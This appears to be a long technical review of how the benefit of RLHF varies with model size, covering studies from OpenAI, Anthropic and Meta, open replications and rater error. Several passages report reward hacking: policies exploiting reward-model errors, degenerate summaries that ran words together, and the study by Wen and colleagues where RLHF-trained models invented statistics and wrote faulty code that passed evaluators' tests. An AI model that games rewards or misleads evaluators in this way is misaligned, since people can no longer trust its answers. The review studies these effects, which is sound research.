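Accuracy, like a win rate, has less room to rise near 100%. The 9B policy started with 67.7% of its answers wrong, and its 4.4-point gain removed 6.5% of those errors. The 200B policy's 1.9-point gain would have removed the same share only if its accuracy had started at about 71%. If gains are measured by the change in the odds of a correct answer, as Elo uses the odds of a win, the two would be equal only if the 200B policy had started at about 88%.

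The paper doesn't report the larger policies' starting scores, so this test is incomplete. But an average of 88% on these benchmarks would have been extraordinary for a 2024 model, and even 71% would have been high. If the 200B policy started at 50%, removing the same share of errors would have added about 3.2 points, but it gained 1.9. A ceiling would then explain roughly half of the fall from 4.4 to 1.9 points.

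Some of the remaining difference could come from the training method. Settings that work well at 9B may not be the best at 200B, and using one method for all sizes keeps the comparison clean but prevents any adjustment for size. Reinforcement learning with PPO was also part of the limit. For the 9B policy, choosing the best of several answers with the reward model improved results considerably more than training on the same number of answers per prompt, so the reward model could pick out better answers than the policy learned to write.

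These results also don't measure human ratings directly. A reward model for mathematics learns whether an answer is correct, and the test score doesn't depend on whether people like the answer. The study's closest measure to human ratings is AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, but the published averages for policy size exclude it. With the 9B policy, the smaller reward model produced clearly better policies on AlignBench, the opposite of the result in mathematics. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the human preferences. If so, a trend found with correct answers may not hold for preferences.

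### Whether the reward model must grow with the policy

The main studies pair policies and reward models in different ways. The newest, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), varied the size of each while holding the other fixed. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the reward model's parameter count to the policy's, from the smallest policy to the largest.

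| Study | Policies | Reward model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B and 6.7B | Same size as policy | 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B to 175B | 6B | 4.6 to 0.03 |
| Bai and colleagues, first robustness test | 13M to 52B | 52B | 4,000 to 1 |
| Bai and colleagues, second robustness test | 13M to 52B | Same size as policy | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | 12M | 0.01 to 0.002 |
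| Gao and colleagues, repeat | 1.2B and 6B | 3B | 2.5 to 0.5 |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | 32B | 3.6 to 0.16 |
| Hou and colleagues, repeat | 9B to 200B | 200B | 22 to 1 |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 4B | 6.7 to 0.5 |

A reward model can improve a policy much larger than itself. The 175B InstructGPT gained a great deal from a reward model about 1/29 its size. We can't tell from the ratios how much more it would have gained from a larger reward model.

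Bai and colleagues tested whether policies exploit errors in their reward models. They split their comparison data in half and trained reward models of seven sizes on each half. They then trained policies against the first set of reward models and scored them with the second. If a policy's score rises under the reward model it was trained against but not under one trained on other data, the policy is probably exploiting errors. In one run, the two scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the reward model used for training giving the higher score. The researchers caution that reward models trained on similar data can share faults, so this test may miss some over-optimization.

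In the first set of runs, all seven policies trained against a 52B reward model. In the second, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. The small reward models eventually produced policies that the 52B model scored poorly, while policies could train for longer against larger reward models before the scores diverged from the 52B model's. A study that matches sizes will therefore tend to show larger gains for large policies than a study that uses one strong reward model for every size. This may explain some of the disagreement in the literature, but not the disagreement between Bai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, because both groups kept the reward model fixed.

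Bai and colleagues found that small and large policies had similar reward curves under the 52B reward model. They proposed that developers could save computing by training a small policy and adding its gain to a large model's starting score to estimate how good the large model would become. If Gao and colleagues are right, that estimate would be too high. In their experiment, the gold score rose less for the larger policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both policies, so the proxy score must also have risen less for the larger one.

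The results may differ because a 52-billion-parameter reward model can still distinguish a large policy's better answers, while a proxy reward model with 12 million or 3 billion parameters can't. The policies' different starting points may also explain it. Gao and colleagues' policies had learned from human demonstrations, which may have helped the larger one more and left less for the reward model to add. Bai and colleagues' policies had learned only to behave as if they had a helpful prompt. The gains could also differ modestly between sizes even if the lines on a chart are "roughly parallel."

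Two results suggest that a larger reward model would not be enough to equalize the gains. Larger policies still gained less when Gao and colleagues enlarged the proxy reward model 250-fold, and when Hou and colleagues used a 200B reward model. But in both cases the smaller policies got the larger reward model too, so these results don't show what happens when a developer enlarges the policy and reward model together. The 9B policy in the table above gained 2.8 points with a 9B reward model, while the 200B policy gained 1.9 with a 32B reward model. If a 200B reward model raised the 200B policy's gain to at least 2.8 points, the gains would no longer decline when the reward model grows with the policy. Hou and colleagues chart the runs with the 200B reward model but don't give the numbers in the text.

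Replacing the 9B reward model with the 32B one raised the 9B policy's average gain on reasoning tasks from 2.8 to 4.5 points when training sampled four answers per prompt, and from 3.9 to 4.8 points when it sampled sixteen. But the larger reward model also led to a bigger drop on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. With sixteen samples, the policy's score fell from 71.4 to 69.4 under the 32B reward model, compared with 71.1 under the 9B one.

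Developers can also replace the reward model during training instead of enlarging it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing a distance d into k equal rounds and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. The gold score at the end rises by

β d log k

The gain at the peak of an ordinary run is βd, so covering the same distance in four rounds would raise it to about 2.4βd. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as accurate as the last. Bai and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 74% to 67% as replies improved, which suggests that assumption is optimistic, but their policies did improve when they collected new comparisons along the way.

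### A larger policy that declines sooner

Raychev and colleagues studied short stories, which no program can check for correctness. Their reward models are "generative", meaning that a language model reads two stories and writes which one is better instead of scoring each one. The gold model was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on votes on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, were then trained on its choices. Some of them gave only a verdict, while the "Thinking" models wrote out their reasoning first.

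The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy generates two stories, the reward model selects one, and the update makes the selected story more likely relative to the rejected one. This method needs neither a numerical reward nor PPO. The researchers used the gold model to compare policies from different stages of training and computed Elo scores from its choices.

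With a 4B reward model that gave direct verdicts, larger policies reached higher gold ratings across the range from 0.6B to 8B. With a 4B Thinking model as the reward model, the 8B policy again peaked highest, but it did so after about 130 training steps and then declined. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended around step 460.

This looks like the early over-optimization that Gao and colleagues expected in their larger policy and did not find. One result is plotted against training steps and the other against distance from the starting policy, so a larger policy could peak in fewer steps by moving faster. In the earlier study, however, the larger policy moved more slowly, which makes the contrast sharper. The Thinking reward models were more accurate than the direct ones on stories written by people, yet they produced policies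 with lower gold peaks in seven of eight matched settings. At 0.6B, the smallest policy size, the Thinking model did slightly better. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will perform when a policy starts producing new kinds of answer, and the best reward model may differ from one policy to another.

Enlarging the reward model helped even when it was already as large as the policy. Each score below is the average of a run's five highest gold ratings. The score for a 4B policy with a 4B Thinking model is calculated from the reported difference between the two kinds of model.

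| Policy | Reward model | Direct verdict | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

With direct verdicts, doubling the size of the policy raised the rating by 178 Elo, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by 46. With Thinking models, doubling the policy added about 76 Elo, and doubling the reward model added about 162. A larger policy gained much more from the same 4B reward model with direct verdicts than with Thinking models, so the number of parameters doesn't determine whether a reward model is strong enough for a policy.

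These ratings measure how good each policy was after training, not how much it improved. The paper doesn't report ratings from before training, and an 8B model presumably wrote better stories than a 4B model from the start, so the gain from a reward model of the policy's own size could have grown or shrunk with policy size. The gold ratings may also be a poor substitute for human ones. In the direct-verdict run with a 4B policy and a 4B reward model, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Someone reading several of them would surely notice, but the gold model compared only two stories at a time. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of run, it picked the direct-verdict policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm those policies' advantage.

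### Checked answers in place of a reward model

Researchers can test the effect of policy size without a learned reward model by using math problems, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, on about 50,000 problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. They ran each configuration three times using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. Hou and colleagues had found that GRPO and PPO gave largely similar results, so the choice of algorithm is unlikely to explain a large difference between the studies.

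Larger models learned more from the same number of problems. If L is the share of test problems a model gets wrong, N its number of parameters and X the amount of data or computing used in training, the results followed

log L = −k(N) log X + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

E(N) reflects the starting ability of a model of size N, and k(N) is its learning efficiency, the rate at which errors fall during training. Efficiency rises with size towards a limit, K_max, and reaches half that limit when N equals N₀. In these experiments, efficiency rose more slowly beyond 32B. An equation of the same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

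The contrast with Hou and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because one study measures the proportion of errors removed and the other measures the gain in percentage points. In an invented example, a small model has an efficiency of 0.05 and a large one has 0.10, so ten times as much training removes 11% of the small model's errors and 21% of the large one's. If the small model started with 90% of its answers wrong and the large one with 45%, the small model gains 9.8 points and the large one 9.3, even though the large one is twice as efficient.

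That can explain the whole disagreement only if the 200B policy in the earlier study started at about 71% or higher. If it started lower, it removed a smaller share of its errors than the 9B policy did, while larger models in the experiments with checked answers removed a larger share. The most natural explanation is that the learned reward model limited the larger policies' gains, since an answer checker doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves. But the two studies used different models, problems and starting points, and neither trained the same policies with both kinds of reward.

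Human ratings have no equivalent of the answer checker, so a developer who wants people to like a model's stories or advice has to rely on people's comparisons of answers or on a model trained to predict those comparisons. Either may become less reliable as the answers get better. Even with checked answers, training on mathematics barely improved programming or science scores, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

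## What later model families show: Llama 2 and open replications

The clearest test of how the gain from RLHF depends on model size would start with models that had the same pretraining, train every size with the same recipe, and have people compare each model with the version it started from. Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and an open replication of OpenAI's summarization study come close. But Meta published no human comparisons between a Llama 2 model and its earlier version, and the replication used GPT-3.5 instead of human raters. The two studies are therefore more useful for identifying what can distort a trend with size than for measuring the trend.

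### Five rounds of training

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned its pretrained models into chat models. Meta began with SFT on 27,540 examples. When its researchers checked 180 of these by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so they moved most of their annotation budget to comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how much better their choice was, from "significantly" to "negligibly". In 14 weekly batches, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had used in 2022.

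The researchers used these comparisons to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. As new batches of comparisons arrived, they updated the reward models and trained new policies, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The first four versions used rejection sampling, in which the 70B model generated several answers to each prompt and the researchers fine-tuned on the answer a reward model scored highest, as if it were a demonstration. They trained V3 only on answers from V2, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, they also included the best answers from earlier rounds.

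For V5, the researchers added PPO after rejection sampling. In a round of rejection sampling, all the answers come from the same fixed policy, while PPO updates the policy after each batch, so later answers come from the updated policy. PPO used the safety model's score if the prompt was risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness model's score.

### Progress against ChatGPT

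Touvron and colleagues tracked progress between rounds by comparing each version's answers with ChatGPT's on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. Because these reward models could favor a model trained to score well on them, the researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller with GPT-4, but the last version still won more than 60% of the time.

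The paper doesn't state which model size these curves cover. It was probably 70B, since that model produced the samples for every round. The curves therefore show that repeated rounds improved a model, as judged by other models, but not how the improvement depended on size.

Human raters preferred the 70B model to ChatGPT by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did as a judge. In a separate evaluation, they preferred the 70B model's answer on 36% of prompts and ChatGPT's on 32.5%, and rated the other 31.5% as ties. Without the ties, the 70B model won 52.6% of comparisons, a lead of about 18 Elo. A 60% win rate would be a lead of 70 Elo. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the gap between them may not be due entirely to the judges, but GPT-4's figure shouldn't be treated as a human rating.

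### Human ratings at four sizes

Meta's human evaluation used single prompts and longer conversations covering factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and casual dialogue. Three annotators compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The last column gives Llama 2-Chat's results.

| Llama 2-Chat | Opponent | Prompts | Result |
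|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MPT-7B-chat | 3,210 | Won on 60% of prompts |
| 13B | Vicuna-13B | 3,307 | Ahead (charted only) |
| 34B | Vicuna-33B | 3,307 | Won on more than 75% |
| 34B | Falcon-40B-instruct | 3,877 | Won on more than 75% |
| 70B | ChatGPT | 4,173 | Won on 36%, tied on 31.5% |
| 70B | PaLM-bison | 4,012 | Ahead by a large margin |

The table doesn't establish whether RLHF does more for larger models, because the opponents change along with model size. The apparent benefit of RLHF grows from 7B to 34B and shrinks from 34B to 70B, but ChatGPT was a much harder opponent than Falcon, whose answers were often only a sentence or two long. Even a fixed opponent would have shown only how good each chat model was, not how much RLHF had improved it, because none of the opponents was a Llama 2 model before RLHF.

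ChatGPT's system prompt also affected the results. Meta first gave ChatGPT the same system prompt (a paragraph of standing instructions placed before the conversation) as Llama 2-Chat. When Meta removed it from ChatGPT, the 70B Llama 2-Chat model's win rate rose from 36% to 44% overall, and to nearly 49% on single questions. That eight-point overall change is as large as many of the differences between model sizes that studies try to explain.

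Agreement among the annotators, measured by Gwet's AC2 (where 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models they were comparing. It was near the bottom of that range for the 70B model and ChatGPT, which were closely matched, and near the top for the 34B model and Falcon. The prompts left out programming and reasoning, where a larger model's advantage might have been clearer.

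Meta reports one before-and-after result from human testers for its smallest model, the 7B. Experts trying to provoke unsafe answers initially found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour, and 0.45 after several rounds of testing and further training. This drop reflects all of the safety training, not just RLHF, and Meta gives no matching figures for the larger models.

### Small models that learned from the large one

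Only the 70B Llama 2 model went through rejection sampling. The smaller models learned from answers that the 70B model generated and the reward model selected. This is distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, and it makes the small models' gains hard to interpret. Some of a 7B model's improvement comes from the preferences used to select the answers, and some comes from the larger model that generated them.

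For example, suppose a 7B SFT model is rated 100 Elo and a 70B one 300, and that RLHF on each model's own answers would add 200 to both. If the 7B model instead learns from the 70B model's selected answers and reaches 380, its measured gain is 280. RLHF then appears to help the smaller model more, even though the human preferences alone would have helped both equally.

Anthropic distilled its small models before RLHF began, which would make their gains look smaller, while Meta distilled during the RLHF rounds, which would make the gains look larger. Comparing the two families would therefore be misleading even if both companies had published human win rates at every size. Touvron and colleagues left the study of distillation's effect for future work.

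The PPO stage has a bias in the other direction. Meta set the KL coefficient β at 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and at 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models, so the larger policies paid half as much for moving away from their starting points. During much of Anthropic's training, the reward rose by about c√K, where K is the KL divergence. If the same held here, the best trade-off between reward and penalty would be at

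√K = c/(2β)

gain in reward = c²/(2β)

Halving β would then double the gain and quadruple the divergence. Meta's runs may not have reached that point, since they lasted only 200 to 400 updates and the researchers could stop them early. But the lower β meant the larger models could improve more, while the smaller ones benefited from distillation because they learned from a better model's outputs. We can't tell which effect was larger.

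Distillation may have affected the benchmark results. After all the fine-tuning, the Llama 2 models gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 57.0% of TruthfulQA questions at 7B, 62.2% at 13B, 67.2% at 34B and 64.1% at 70B. The 70B model had scored 50.2% after pretraining, so it gained 14 points. The 7B model gained more if it scored below 43% after pretraining, which is likely because it is much weaker. In Anthropic's experiments, however, the improvement on TruthfulQA grew with size. Learning from the 70B model's answers could explain why Meta's small model did so well, although the two companies also used different data and scoring.

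To separate these effects, Meta would have had to train each size with rejection sampling on its own answers and have people compare the result with the SFT model. Since every size went through PPO, Meta could have run a different test with less work by having people rate each model just before and just after that stage. This would have shown what PPO added, but not what the earlier rounds had added.

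### The summarization study with open models

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated OpenAI's experiment on Reddit summaries without distillation. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT on about 117,000 human-written summaries, reward-model training on about 93,000 comparisons and a million episodes of PPO. They used the same learning rate for all three steps and every size, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each step. They repeated the training with four random seeds.

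Larger models did better at every step. Larger SFT models wrote summaries that shared more words and phrases with the references, and larger PPO models wrote summaries that beat the references more often. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed the 1.3B RLHF model that OpenAI had released.

These results confirm the order of the finished models, but the gain from PPO also depends on the SFT models' win rates, which the paper shows only on a chart. If the 6.9B SFT model won half of its comparisons, as a perfect imitator of the references would, PPO added nearly 240 Elo. If it won only 43%, as OpenAI's 13B supervised model did with human raters, PPO added almost 290. Both rough estimates use the best run, so the average gain was probably smaller.

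The reward models' accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred rose with size, from 62.8% at 1B to 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. That is about 2.2 percentage points per doubling of parameters, close to the 1.8 that Stiennon and colleagues measured. As in the original study, the policy and the reward model increased in size together, so a larger gain at 6.9B would not show that a larger policy alone benefits more.

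*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem by taking the preferences for all three model sizes from a single reward model, which keeps the source of feedback fixed as the policy grows. It starts from the SFT models that Huang and colleagues released. The design is good for studying policy size, but it doesn't test classic RLHF or human ratings, because it trains with DPO and similar methods instead of PPO and uses a reward model in place of people.

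### Two failed runs at 1 billion parameters

Two PPO runs at 1B failed. Their policies moved very far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that the policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces, as in a summary that began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

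PPO worked as intended in these runs, since both reached a higher total reward than the other 1B runs, even after the KL penalty. They failed because of over-optimization, so they are only weak evidence that a 1B policy is too small to learn from human feedback. Training a 1B policy against the 6.9B reward model might have avoided the problem, but Huang and colleagues did not report that test.

The estimated trend also depends on whether failed runs are counted. Suppose the two successful 1B runs won 55% of their comparisons and the two failed ones won 15%. The average is 35%, which suggests that PPO made the small model worse, while the successful runs alone suggest that it made the model better than the references. A developer who can discard a bad run would care about the 55%, but one with the budget for only one run should care about the 35%. Small models may therefore gain about as much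 as larger ones when training succeeds, but be more likely to fail in training.

This would help reconcile earlier results. Anthropic's small policies were harder to train stably, yet they ended up with better human ratings. Studies that report only one run per size could by chance find a large gain or a large loss for small models.

### What GPT-3.5 measured

Huang and colleagues adapted the instructions for their judge from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. That paper checked its own judge, GPT-4, with a human study of 275 judgments comparing DPO with PPO, 200 comparing PPO at two sampling settings, and 125 comparing SFT with PPO. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead and did not report how often it agreed with people.

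In their tests of the reward models, the 2.8B model chose the same summary as GPT-3.5 in 72.6% of cases and the 6.9B model in 76.7%, but the 1B model did so in only about 37%. Yet the 1B model agreed with the human labelers 62.8% of the time, about 26 percentage points more often than with GPT-3.5. If both tests used the same pairs, the labelers and GPT-3.5 must have disagreed on at least a quarter of them, and so agreed on at most about 75%. Agreement of 75% would be close to that between two people in the original study, but the true figure could be much lower.

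An agreement rate of 37% is strange because random choices would give 50%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the 1B reward model had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's, though an error in the test is also possible. Either way, the judge agreed with the larger reward models much more often than with the smallest one. A policy trained against a larger reward model would then get better marks partly because of that agreement, so some of the rise in win rates with size could reflect it rather than a difference that people would notice.

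Length may explain some of the improvement, but not all of it. PPO summaries were generally longer than SFT summaries, and the PPO models' win rate rose with length. But when the researchers compared summaries of similar relative length, PPO still did better than SFT at every length.

### The same model with different training methods

*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) also reports win rates for Pythia-2.8B before and after PPO. It proposes a new training method and compares it with older ones on the same Reddit data. GPT-4 judged the summaries against the references, and the Elo gains below are calculated from those win rates.

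| Pythia-2.8B | Win rate | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.5% | |
| PPO | 57.3% | 62 Elo |
| Best-of-n | 58.3% | 69 Elo |
| DPO | 61.2% | 90 Elo |
| Value gradient flow | 68.1% | 142 Elo |

With model size and data held fixed, the gain ranges from 62 to 142 Elo depending on the training method. In OpenAI's original experiment, the larger RLHF model scored only about 70 Elo higher than one a fifth its size. The choice of training method can therefore matter as much as a fivefold difference in parameters. The low figure for PPO may partly reflect less careful tuning, since researchers have more reason to tune a method they are proposing than one they want to beat.

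PPO did not improve the same model on Anthropic's conversations. The SFT model's replies won 46.2% of comparisons against the replies crowdworkers had chosen, and the PPO model's won 45.5%. On this task, the SFT model had been trained to imitate the chosen replies, so it had already learned some of the crowdworkers' preferences and PPO had less to add.

### Models under half a billion parameters

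Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five still smaller models with one PPO recipe. They argue that success at this scale depends on the SFT model's fluency and the reward model's ability to distinguish good text from bad, not on the number of parameters. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and suggest that PPO needs a starting perplexity below 20.

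The researchers ran the study without human participants. They made the "rejected" texts by cutting good ones short, shuffling their sentences or attaching a continuation from another text. They then estimated how often a reward model would score the PPO model's text above the SFT model's, where 50% means no gain.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/Daily Mail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48.6% | 45.7% | 48.6% |
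| SmolLM2-135M | 53.0% | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 52.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 59.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 59.9% | 45.9% | 39.9% |

On simple children's stories, the gain rose with model size, from slightly negative at 70M to about 70 Elo at 410M. On news articles, no model gained. On encyclopedia text, the largest model lost about 71 Elo, while the slightly smaller SmolLM2-360M gained 45. The same recipe can therefore produce a rising trend across sizes, no trend or a reversal, depending on the text.

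The encyclopedia results support the argument about fluency. SmolLM2-360M had a perplexity of 16.7 on that text and Pythia-410M had 25.4, so the more fluent model gained despite having fewer parameters. But reward fell in three of the eight cases with a perplexity below 20, all on news, though one of the falls was negligible. All the statistically significant gains also came from the two largest models. Within each family, larger models were more fluent on every kind of text, so the experiment can't fully separate fluency from size.

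Haque and colleagues also found software faults that could distort a comparison of sizes. Some versions of a standard training library freeze the parameters that PPO should update without warning, so training finishes without changing the model and a researcher would record no gain. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic could also make PPO's probability ratios exceed a million in the first few steps. Some of the instability that people have attributed to small models may therefore come from the software. Even with these faults fixed, each run covered only 8,000 texts (250 steps of 32), compared with a million episodes for the Pythia summarizers. The study shows how small models respond to a short period of PPO training, and longer training could have helped or harmed them.

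### When the baseline already contains human preferences

Meta changed its method again for Llama 3 in 2024. It tried PPO but found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to pick the best answer to each prompt, typically from 10 to 30 candidates. It then fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers and applied DPO. Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred, which gave the reward model a third, better example to learn from.

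In this sequence, supervised fine-tuning already uses human preferences, because the model imitates answers that a reward model has selected. After the first round, those answers come from a model that has been through DPO. Comparing Llama 3 before and after its last DPO stage would therefore measure only what that stage added and miss the effect of the preferences used to select the answers. The share of the total effect that it misses could differ between the 8B, 70B and 405B models.

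The same problem affects Llama 2 from its second round onward. A developer could still measure the whole effect of human feedback by training a second model of each size on demonstrations alone and having raters compare the two. With models this large, the company would have to pay for a second model it doesn't plan to release. A clean result is therefore most likely to come from smaller open families such as Pythia, where each run is cheap enough to repeat.

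## Whether human ratings mean the same for small and large models

Win rates are based on raters' choices, and raters make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, while others favor a particular kind of answer, such as a long or flattering one. Either kind can make RLHF look more or less useful than it is. If the mistakes change as models grow, the measured relationship between model size and the gain from RLHF would reflect the raters as well as the models.

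### Random errors

Suppose raters record the wrong choice in a share f of comparisons. If p is the win rate that error-free raters would produce, the observed win rate is

observed = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If 20% of raters' choices are flipped, a true win rate of 85% is measured as 71% (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2), and the measured lead falls from 301 Elo to 156. More comparisons would narrow the margin of error around 71%, but they wouldn't move the estimate closer to 85%.

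Even a constant error rate makes large gains look more alike than they are. If 20% of ratings are flipped, a true lead of 100 Elo appears as 59, and a true lead of 500 appears as 208. A model can then win at most 80% of comparisons, which limits its observed lead to 241 Elo.

When Bai and colleagues checked about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor beside OpenAI's studies. If two people make independent errors at the same rate f, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

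agreement = (1 − f)² + f²

Agreement of 63% then implies that crowdworkers and researchers each err about a quarter of the time. (If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%.) The labelers in OpenAI's 2020 summarization study agreed with researchers 77% of the time, which implies an error rate of 13%. A true win rate of 85% would therefore be measured as about 68% with Anthropic's raters and 76% with OpenAI's, so the two companies' Elo gains are not on quite the same scale, even apart from differences between their models. The 63% may be somewhat low, however, because Anthropic's reward model also did several points worse on this sample than on its full test set.

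Random errors in ratings do less damage to training than to the final measurement, because they largely cancel out over many comparisons. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Averaging over many raters doesn't remove errors they share. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with dead links, and a reward model trained on such choices can learn to give higher scores to replies that merely appear to offer evidence. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it scored a detailed explanation of US presidential elections, with subtle errors, above "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer." Anthropic's researchers had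 written the misleading explanation themselves, and it probably differed from the model-written replies in the training data, so the example may exaggerate the problem.

### Close calls between good answers

It is too simple to assume that raters err equally often in every comparison. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which under that assumption implies an error rate of about 16% and a maximum possible win rate of 84%. But 175B InstructGPT beat raw GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, so its answer would have had to be better practically every time. Raters probably seldom err when one answer misses the point and err much more often when both are good. Meta's annotators likewise agreed least when they compared closely matched models.

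Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reward models, which became less accurate on pairs of replies as the researchers raised the minimum score both replies had to exceed. They say this is because sophisticated replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two excellent replies differ less in quality than two random ones. They therefore expected diminishing returns from further RLHF once a policy's scores were high.

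With larger models, both answers in a pair are more often good, so raters may make more errors when comparing them. In a hypothetical example, RLHF raises both a small and a large model by a true 200 Elo. If raters flip 10% of their choices for the small model and 30% for the large one, the measured gains are 154 and 73 Elo, so the large model appears to have gained less than half as much.

This kind of error could make larger models appear to gain less, but it can't explain the results of Gao and colleagues or Hou and colleagues, who used no human raters to score their policies. It matters more for Anthropic's chart, where the gains in human ratings were about equal at all sizes. If the crowdworkers erred more often on the large models' replies, the true gain grew with size.

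### Approval without correctness

RLHF can also raise ratings by making wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For each task, the researchers trained a supervised model further with PPO.

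For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

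The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced an answer. Their approval rose in every setting, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
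|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions and problems that both models got wrong, which makes the comparison fair. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used all their time on the questions and wrote slightly more tests for the RLHF model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The model had learned to invent statistics and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests.

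As a control, Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead. Correctness rose, and the evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers than they did with the imperfect rewards.

Both language models had about 7 billion parameters, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect grows with size. On tasks that a large model can usually do, misleading answers should inflate its gain less than a small model's, because it gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers, and RLHF raises their approval of wrong ones from 40% to 65% without changing how often the model is right. A small model that is right half the time goes from 60% approval to 72.5%. A large model that is right 80% of the time goes from 72% to 77%. Even if evaluators came to approve every wrong answer from the large model, its approval would rise by only 12 points, less than the small model's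 12.5. On tasks hard enough that the large model fails as often as a small model does on easier ones, its approval could rise by as much, and it may be better at misleading evaluators.

### A flaw in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment and found a serious flaw. During PPO, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, PPO could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. In the rerun, the policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

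Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the task-specific setting or repeat the human evaluation. The code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the researchers would be surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

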